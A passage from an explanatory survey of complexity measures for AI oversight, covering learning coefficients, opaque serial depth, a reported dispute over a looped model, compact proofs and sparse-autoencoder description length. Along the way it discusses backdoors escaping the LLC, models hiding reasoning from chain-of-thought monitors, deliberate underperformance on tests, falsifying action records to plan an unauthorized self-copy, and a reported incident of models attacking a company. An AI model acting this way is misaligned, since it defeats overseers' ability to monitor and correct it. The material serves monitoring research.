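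Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the most direct evidence about interpretability in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified the parts of Pythia-1B that help it match brackets, by altering those parts' outputs and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They then measured how tightly each of the model's 144 components constrained its own weights, at 154 checkpoints. If the two approaches describe the same thing, a component's weights should become more tightly constrained as the component becomes more important to the task.

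Changes in the average curvature of the loss, a simpler quantity related to the LLC, correlated modestly with changes in a component's importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, generally followed changes in importance across the components but did not reflect the growth of a bracket-matching component that had already formed.

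Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual estimator at this scale. With a pull of the usual strength, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the trained network's immediate surroundings. Making the pull strong enough to prevent this left the estimate almost entirely dependent on the pull. Other researchers had already applied the LLC and related methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores outputs during training), but they had no reference for how far the sampler could safely move the weights.

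### Measuring complexity from gradients

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, avoid sampling altogether. For each input *x*, they calculate the gradient φ(*x*), a list of how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. Their measure compares the gradients for pairs of inputs:

FC = 1 − average of cos² θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If all the gradients point the same way, changing the output for one input changes it for all the others too, so the model has little freedom and FC is 0. If they are at right angles, the model can adjust each answer separately and FC is 1.

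For the straight line *y* = *a* + *bx* and the inputs 0 and 1, the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so cos² θ is 1/2 and FC is 0.5. Adding a term *cx*² makes the gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which raises FC to 0.67. Allerbo and Schön proved that their measure agrees with several older measures, each for a single kind of model. For example, it rises with the degree of a polynomial model and the number of splits in a decision tree, and it falls as a nearest-neighbor method averages over more neighbors.

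Computing FC for *n* inputs takes about *n*² comparisons, but a representative sample of inputs is enough for most models. A neural network's gradients change during training, so the full measure averages FC over the training steps and gives more weight to steps that reduced the loss more, which requires a record of the training run. Large language models would require much more computation, since each gradient has an entry for every parameter and the definition requires one gradient for every possible output token.

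Allerbo and Schön studied double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises, and falls again as the model grows. When they plotted error against FC instead of size, the second fall disappeared for neural networks but remained for two kinds of model whose gradients stay fixed during training. Some of the larger networks had lower FC than smaller ones, so FC carries information beyond parameter count. Allerbo and Schön did not test FC on language models or compare it with any oversight outcome.

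FC also depends on how a developer writes the model. Rewriting the line as *y* = *a* + 10*b*′*x* allows the same set of lines, but the gradients become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and FC rises from 0.5 to 0.99. This rise has some meaning, because the rewriting affects how the model learns, but the learning coefficient would stay the same.

### Does a higher value mean a harder model to interpret?

A network with more constrained weights would plausibly take longer to explain. But none of these experiments measured how much work an explanation took, so there is no direct evidence that the LLC tracks the interpretability burden. Even if it does, a network with a high LLC may still be easy to oversee. The telephone-directory network, for example, is easy to check but would probably have a high LLC.

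The researcher Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection in 2023. Singular learning theory counts a solution as simple if it occupies a large volume of weight space, so it is circular to say that networks learn simple functions because they prefer a low learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example with one weight:

*f*(*x*, *w*) = *w*⁸ *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸) *f*₂(*x*)

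Let *f*₁ return its input unchanged, and let *f*₂ be a huge random lookup table. The model computes *f*₁ at *w* = 1, where λ is 1/2, and *f*₂ at *w* = 0, where λ is 1/16. The lookup table therefore counts as simpler, because its coefficient is lower. They reply that the example is contrived, because a real network's weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. That may well be right, but they present it as a conjecture.

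The LLC is more promising as a signal of when to inspect a model. A developer could estimate it at frequent checkpoints, using the same settings, and run closer tests wherever the curve changes direction. Some dangerous capabilities may develop too gradually to show up this way. Supporters of the approach accept this but argue that sudden changes are the hardest to anticipate and so the most useful to detect. Another limitation is that most of the evidence comes from pretraining. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning, but Urdshals and colleagues say their framework can't yet explain what models gain from post-training.

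The LLC would be especially likely to miss backdoors. If the data used for the estimate never contain the trigger, weights that serve only the backdoor can change freely without affecting the loss, so the LLC does not count them as used. An overseer could fix this by adding the trigger to the data, but only if they already knew the trigger.

The LLC would also make a poor regulatory target. Lau and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered it in their image classifiers, but nobody has shown that this makes a network easier to oversee. A developer could also get a lower estimate without changing the model, by stopping the sampler before the loss had levelled off.

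## Measuring how much a model can reason without writing it down

The LLC estimates how many of a network's parameters matter, but it doesn't measure how many steps in a row the network can carry out. An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought needs to know that number of steps, because a plan that takes only a few can stay inside the model, while a longer one may have to appear in the text.

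### Running time as a kind of complexity

The idea that a long computation is itself a kind of complexity is older than language models. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, developed it in the 1980s under the name logical depth. Roughly, a string is deep if every short description of it takes a long time to unpack. In a simple version of the definition, the depth of a string *x* is

depth_s(*x*) = min { running time of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* and length(*p*) ≤ K(*x*) + *s* }

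where K(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* and *s* is a small allowance of extra bits. The limit on length is essential. Without it every string would be shallow, because a program that contains a full copy of the string can print it at once.

By this measure, a string of a billion ones and the results of a billion coin tosses are both shallow. The first billion binary digits of pi are deeper, because a short program that prints them has to calculate them. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so depth is evidence that the object's history included a long computation.

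Logical depth is uncomputable because it depends on the Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*). It is also harder to bound than K(*x*), for which any program that prints *x* gives an upper bound. A fast program for *x* gives an upper bound on logical depth only if it is close to the shortest, and nobody can rule out that a much shorter program, still running, will eventually print *x*. For example, someone who knew no formula for pi would mistake its digits for random ones and conclude that they are shallow.

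It is also the wrong measure for oversight, because it counts every step whether or not anyone can read the intermediate results. An overseer cares more about the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer has to write out any calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows (see the first section). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses this limit to argue for monitoring, because a monitor can read any text the model needs to finish a task.

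It matters which tasks really need many steps in sequence, because some only appear to. Suppose a table lists a mail-forwarding address for each of a million addresses. Following one letter through 1,024 forwardings seems to take 1,024 steps. But a parallel machine can first work out where two forwardings lead from every address, then use those results to work out where four lead, and so on, doubling the number each round until it reaches 1,024 after ten rounds.

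Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, which means finding the best action in each situation when each action leads to various situations with known probabilities. An ordinary computer can solve this in a reasonable time. Under widely believed conjectures, though, no circuit of reasonable size can solve it if the circuit's depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

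Liu, Preechakul and colleagues treat a model that always answers after one forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth. However wide it is, such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve using gates that can take a majority vote. Liu and colleagues accept that much of machine learning consists of finding shortcuts, but argue that every task has some serial work that no shortcut can remove.

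These results apply to problems whose size grows without limit, so they don't show that a particular 60-layer model can't plan a particular act of sabotage, which is a problem of fixed size.

The argument also shows only that information must pass through the text, and a reader may not understand it. Theorists have shown that a transformer could in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no efficient test would detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to evade monitors this way. But in the stress tests they cite, models that needed their chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing.

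### From the argument to a number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat a whole run as one large circuit, in which each token comes from its own copy of the network and wires carry the earlier tokens into that copy. The user marks some points in the circuit as readable, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between readable points:

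opaque serial depth = max over readable points *u* of Depth(f_*u*)

Here f_*u* is the function that produces *u* from the readable points before it, and Depth(f) is the circuit depth of a function f, as defined in the first section.

The number of gates must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters, S, to rule out giant lookup tables. It could grow as S² or S³, but not as 2^S. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other contrived circuits might still meet this limit, and suggest it may be wise to count only circuits that experts consider reasonable.

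The researchers calculate an upper bound from the network as its developers built it:

1. Start at a readable point and trace backward through the operations that produced it.
2. Add up the depth of each operation. Changing every number separately costs 1. Combining *n* numbers in pairs, for instance by adding them, costs log₂ *n* rounded up.
3. Where several paths meet, keep the longest.
4. Stop on reaching another readable point.

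For the small network in the first section, this gives a depth of 9, as before. Now suppose the software runs the network three times, feeding each output back as the next input. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if an overseer can read the number that passes between runs, but otherwise the upper bound is 27. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which points the user marks as readable.

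Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, though neither gives an exact rule. The first is to test how well someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the information at that point, as in the monitoring tests described earlier. This requires a trained model. The second is to check whether training mainly pushed the information there to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers.

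### The depth of real models

The researchers worked out upper bounds by hand for four of Google's Gemma 3 models, treating tokens as readable. They also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in the text, and both depths are for the longest text the model accepts.

| Model | Formula | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
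| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours for a new design and is easy to get wrong. The program takes a few seconds and doesn't need trained weights. Its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses simplifications. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the network could include the constant in a sum it already calculates.

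Depth measures something that parameter count doesn't. The largest of these models has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The program also gave a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token, a depth of 4,096, well under half the figure for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But they evaluated only one such design, on texts of 512 tokens, and chose its number of layers, 28, themselves.

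Differences between types of design matter more. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each activation vector, and R is the number of steps in the chain of thought. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Longest unreadable path | Growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | One forward pass | L (log T + log D) |
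| Network with recurrent blocks | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | Every pass in the chain | L R (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | Every past computation that fed the memory | No limit from L, T or D |

Lengthening a text from a thousand tokens to a million adds only about ten steps to each attention layer of a transformer. The same change can add about a million steps to a recurrent network, where each token's state depends on the previous token's state.

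Depth is a property of the function a model computes, so it doesn't depend on how software runs the model. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, can be computed in parallel with only moderately more depth than a transformer, even though it looks deeply recurrent because it usually processes text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, therefore classes Mamba as a moderate increase in depth.

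Text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and revise it repeatedly, are harder to judge. If every draft consists of readable tokens, the model's depth is the depth of one revision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a series of readable drafts may still explain much less than a chain of thought, which often lays out the argument in order.

### A fixed rule for readable steps

Because so much depends on what counts as readable, Redwood Research proposed a version with a fixed rule, called NLS depth. (The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.) A step counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

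- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually all the tokens it can output there got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with a defined purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- The developer has not changed the model so that the tokens stand for some other kind of data.
- Training doesn't adjust earlier steps by sending gradients back through the tokens.

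The fourth condition mostly follows from the others, but Redwood states it separately because such gradients would be especially likely to make a representation drift into a form people can't read.

COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a token, so its reasoning steps don't count as readable. Steps also don't count as readable in "abstract" chains of thought, which use newly invented tokens with no set relation to human language, or in methods that feed in a weighted average of several tokens.

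Without the third condition, a developer could meet the other conditions by training one network to translate hidden states into long passages of text and another to translate them back, then inserting the pair between forward passes. Every step would look like text, but the text could be an arbitrary code for the hidden state.

Redwood also changed the circuit. Each gate can be any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. These gates can do more work at once than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so depths come out lower. For Gemma 3 1B, each of the 22 layers that look back at most 512 tokens costs 73, each of the four layers that read the full text costs 79, and choosing the output token costs 32:

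22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The earlier figure for the same model was 4,490. Both are valid bounds under their own rules, but comparing figures from developers who used different rules would be meaningless.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of S tokens, the approximate formula is

NLS depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Most of this comes from sums. In each layer, three sums run over *d* numbers. One runs over the inner width of the small network, usually 4*d*, which costs log₂ *d* + 2. Another runs over the numbers in an attention head, usually about 128, which costs 7, and one runs over the text. The remaining operations cost about 8, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, the formula gives 1,976, which is very close to the detailed count.

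For a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 (2¹³) numbers, processing a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| System | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same layers, run eight times for each token | 8 × 5,160 | 41,280 |
| The same model, reasoning for 1,000 steps in hidden states | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

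The first figure applies to the whole run, however much the model writes. The model can also write memories, summaries of earlier work and messages to other agents without raising it. Doubling *d* would add only 240.

The eightfold figure for the looped model holds only if early loops can't read what later loops stored for previous tokens. If they can, an unreadable path continues from token to token, and the depth grows with the length of the text. In the third system, adding some readable text alongside the hidden states would not reduce the depth as long as the hidden path stayed unbroken.

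Redwood found that no open model with a written chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Combined with standard scaling laws and a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, this implies growth of about 22% a year, or a doubling every three to four years. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about ten years to match the effect of eight loops and decades to produce anything like the third system. A large jump in depth would therefore be a clear sign that a developer had changed the type of design.

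### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model, and that models built this way would reveal less of their thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, wrote that the technique was recurrent depth, which means looping part of the network, as in the second system above. After the model came out, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the design as a rumor and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning.

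Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Other critics told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

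Pachocki and his colleagues replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Redwood Research quotes Pachocki as saying that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

This is evidence against the most alarming interpretation, because a model that reasoned for hundreds of steps in hidden states would exceed that limit. But outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, so they can't turn the statement into a number. Redwood adds that the models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. An increase that large would take roughly four to six years at the historical rate for open models.

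It is less clear whether greater depth made Astra harder to monitor. Its scores on OpenAI's monitoring tests fell, mostly because it wrote less. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant factor. Pachocki expected the chain of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Two possible reasons are better text prediction and reinforcement learning, whose effects OpenAI measured in the study described in the first section. OpenAI also found in that study that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Several of these factors may have changed between Astra and its predecessor, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of depth.

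### Measuring unwritten reasoning directly

Instead of calculating what a design permits, testers can give a model tasks and require an immediate answer. Gould, Ward and colleagues did this in *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for frontier models without a chain of thought. A time horizon normally comes from fitting a curve to the results, such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

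where *t* is the time that a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of six minutes and *k* = 1, it would solve 86% of one-minute problems and 13% of 40-minute problems.

A model's ability to reason without writing doesn't have to rise in proportion to its depth. The mathematics figures quoted earlier for answers without written working were about 40 minutes for Astra and about six minutes for models that UK AISI had tested before. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, while Redwood Research estimates that depth increased at most threefold. The comparison is rough, because the two ratios are based on different units and the earlier models may not include Astra's immediate predecessor. Still, training evidently has a large effect on how much a model does within a given depth. In *Hillclimbing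 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that base models that predict text better lead to finished models that are better at answering without a chain of thought. Two models with the same design and depth could therefore differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down.

A serious weakness of direct tests is that it's hard to get a model to do its best. Redwood Research notes that in *Think Fast* it was unclear how much the poor results came from a lack of ability and how much from the models not trying hard to find the answer. Fine-tuning a model on similar tasks would help, but too much might teach it new abilities, and with too little, testers might not notice that the model was deliberately underperforming. Developers also can't run these tests until they have trained the model, whereas they can calculate depth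 from a design.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish the spread of opaque serial depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They could do this without seeing the models' designs by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

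Companies could also, or instead, compare a new method's effect on ability without written reasoning to its effect on overall ability. The proposal is to measure both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For example, if past models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall, a new design that gained two points without it for every two overall would stand out. This comparison largely removes the effect of general progress, which a time horizon alone does not.

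### Where depth gives the wrong answer

A model's NLS depth would not change if its chain of thought became garbled or misleading, if it drifted into private shorthand during reinforcement learning, or if it learned to fit several steps of reasoning into one forward pass. Redwood Research defined depth this way so that a developer can determine it before training starts. Redwood also suspects that researchers will find it easier to keep the chain of thought honest and legible if models still depend on it.

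A stricter rule could require the chain of thought to stay legible. But then developers would have a reason to train it to look like clean English, which might make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Redwood weakly believes this would be a bad idea. Another rule could require a model to perform just as well after another system rewords its reasoning, which would remove many hidden codes. Developers can't test whether a model meets this requirement before training either.

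Cheap operations cause a different error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, performs two repeated normalizations in each of its 61 layers, and each one adds about 100 to the depth:

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

Each of these operations takes only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Redwood calls the high score a flaw in its definition. Redwood suggests that a developer could justify excluding such an operation by disclosing how much computation it does and how many learned parameters it has, without revealing much else. Gates that accept 256 bits instead of 32 could also compute a whole normalization in one step, though larger operations of the same kind would still be a problem.

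Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is a less clear case. Its extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention that does use learned parameters. Redwood finds this somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. In both cases, Redwood argues that the overestimates are small compared with the jump from written to hidden reasoning. That is a fair answer for a regulator watching for a thousandfold jump, but less helpful to a company choosing between depths of 8,000 and 12,000.

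Even with better accounting of operations, the longest path can miss unreadable computation in groups of agents. Suppose that 1,000 models, each already reasoning for a long time in hidden states, begin to exchange those states instead of text. The amount of computation that nobody can read grows about 1,000 times larger, but the longest path may hardly change because the models work in parallel. Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measure, the most computation that any group of models does without readable text between them. It also asks companies to disclose whether their agents share hidden states or memories, since some ways of sharing them add very little depth.

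Every calculated depth is also only an upper bound, so a higher figure may just mean that a developer spent less time looking for a shallow circuit. Redwood Research asks companies to publish their method, apply the same simplifications to open models, and ideally report each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. This makes the figures more comparable, but a simplification may still suit one design better than another.

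For an overseer, an upper bound at least errs on the safe side. If a model's depth is at most 5,160, any computation that needs a longer chain of gates must pass through readable tokens. But most of those 5,160 gates are stages in adding up long lists of numbers, so the figure is a very poor guide to how many reasoning steps a model could take in a row. A model with 60 layers probably has hundreds of distinct learned operations in sequence.

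Redwood hopes that many dangerous activities, such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company, require the model to go through a longer process of forming and revising a plan. But a model that found a way to falsify the record of its actions could write out the rest of its plan where the monitor never looks. It would then need only enough hidden reasoning to work out how to falsify the record, and nobody knows what depth that requires.

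## Measuring the cost of explaining a model

A developer can calculate a model's opaque serial depth without knowing how the model solves any problem. But anyone who wants to rely on the model's internals has to explain them, and the measures covered so far give only indirect evidence of how much work that takes. A more direct approach is to measure the explanation instead of the model. Explaining a model involves at least finding an explanation, stating it and checking it. Researchers have measured the work of finding an explanation in computing time, its length in bits, and the work of checking it by the length of a proof.

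### Proving that a small network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation it takes to check a proof of a model's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

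The researchers worked out how one of these networks does the task, then confirmed that the others work the same way. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the weight the attention head gives it by about 3.4, so 13 gets about 41 times as much weight as 10. Most of the weight therefore goes to the largest number in the input, which the network copies to its output.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument, which holds for every network of this design, with a calculation on one network's weights. The calculation is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations. To keep a proof short, they had to skip some details of the network and assume the worst about them. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a low bound, but the bound still holds.

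The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which requires no understanding of the network. Each input has four positions with 64 possible numbers in each, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and each additional position would multiply that number by 64. The researchers estimated that the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 50, 3, 17, 20. The largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are distractions. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get this input right if it gets simpler ones right, such as 50, 3, 3, 20 and 50, 17, 17, 20. They therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the first three positions hardly affects these networks, so the researchers could assume the worst order instead of trying each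 one. Each case is then defined by the largest number, the last number, one other number, and how many times that other number appears. There are about 179,000 such cases, 94 times fewer than the full set of inputs. The researchers saved far more computation by calculating the network's main tables once and reusing them for every case.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
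|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows roughly how many numbers someone would still need to look up to know everything the network does, assuming the explanation is right. For the first proof, that is 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion in total.

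Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Proof length and guarantee together therefore come close to measuring the interpretability burden, with the guarantee serving as the stated accuracy.

The proofs in the bottom two rows of the table use the same understanding of the network and are about the same length, but one guarantees twice as much because it bounds a sum better. This is a weakness of the measure, because the result depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Any measured length is therefore only an upper bound on the length needed.

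A network with an accuracy guarantee can also still fail on rare inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the network to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, more than enough to hide a backdoor with a few specific triggers.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was leftover error that followed no pattern the researchers could describe. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables. Replacing the whole product with its main pattern introduced only a small error. Simplifying each of the four tables separately would have shortened the proof, but it required assuming that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

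To see why, suppose a calculation has 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. Their sum will typically be around 0.1, because most of them cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for a sum as large as 1. A deep network has many more places for errors to build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they don't. A long proof may therefore reflect harmless noise in the weights instead of a complicated mechanism. The researchers suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case, but that would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

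The transformers that pick the largest number lack the small network that normally follows the attention step, and this network is harder to simplify. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers that include it and add two numbers modulo 59. They found that its 512 units estimate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin rectangle. This let them prove a limit on the error without trying every pair of numbers. For their main network, the proven limits were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The explanation was probably right, but the proof could confirm it only very loosely.

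Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on their explanation of how the networks work took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but only 0% for about half. Many of the networks with no guarantee worked differently from the explanation, so the failed proofs showed a gap in the researchers' understanding.

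A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and a poor choice can make the guarantee useless. When Wu and colleagues tried to build a proof from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, the guarantee was zero for every network, even though that explanation had correctly identified some properties of individual units.

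*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is. However, the tasks involved have exact right answers, and every proof needs a formal statement of what the network is supposed to do, which nobody has for giving honest advice.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea that a person can recognise.

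Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this description as a message. The sender and receiver share the dictionary, and for each token the sender lists which features are active and how strongly. The number of bits needed is at most about

DL ≈ L₀ (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. The log₂ D term is the cost of picking out one feature.

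A published autoencoder for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active for each token. Each active feature takes about 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits to record its strength, so a token takes 65 × (14.6 + 7), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the original 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

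The formula also leaves out the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. At 8 bits each, these take about 154 million bits. The shorter messages save 3,971 bits per token, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after roughly 39,000 tokens, which is a small amount of text.

Researchers often try to simplify explanations by minimising the number of active features. Taken to the extreme, this would give every possible text its own feature, so only one feature would ever be active. For texts of 128 tokens, the dictionary of features would be impossibly large, and by the same formula each token would take about 2,000 bits, more than with the ordinary autoencoder.

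A milder version of this problem occurs when a dictionary has an extra feature for two ideas that happen to appear together. Suppose two features are each active for 10% of tokens. We can keep both, or replace them with three features, one for the first idea alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together.

| Tokens with both ideas | Active features per token, two features | Active features per token, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
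|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, but it reduces the number of bits only if the two ideas appear together often enough to justify a feature of their own. Counting bits seems closer to how a person would decide whether to split.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by training autoencoders of different sizes to the same accuracy and examining their features. Autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits or vague patterns, while those with very few nearly memorised whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and did not measure whether people understood the shorter descriptions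 more quickly.

### Questions that can take too long to answer

Both kinds of measure apply to an explanation that someone already has. Finding one may be much harder, and complexity theorists have studied how the computing time grows with the size of the model.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, considered models that give a yes-or-no answer based on a list of yes-or-no inputs. For example, a bank might use a model that approves or rejects loans based on 100 facts about the applicant. A rejected applicant or an auditor could ask:

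- Smallest change: How few facts would have to be different to change the decision?
- Checking a reason: Do these particular facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
- Smallest reason: What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision?
- Counting: If we fix some of the facts, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

The difficulty depends on the type of model:

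| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed answer is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For example, if someone proposes changing three facts about the applicant, the bank only has to run the model again to check whether the decision changes. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample quickly proves a claim false, but confirming a true claim may take extremely long.

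For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed answer can be hard. To confirm that five facts guarantee a rejection, an auditor might have to consider all of the about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations of the other 95. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions instead of finding one, and theorists believe they are harder still.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls in an easier complexity class for the first type. By this standard, neural networks are less interpretable than decision trees on every question and less interpretable than linear models on every question but counting, which agrees with common opinion. The ranking of trees and linear models depends on the question, with trees better for counting and linear models better for finding the smallest reason.

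They also proved, under an unproven but widely accepted assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for neural networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. For networks with 60 layers, the theorem guarantees a difference only when the deeper networks have 198, so it wouldn't help a developer choose between 60 and 80. It also covers a simpler kind of network than a transformer.

### Searching for the responsible neurons

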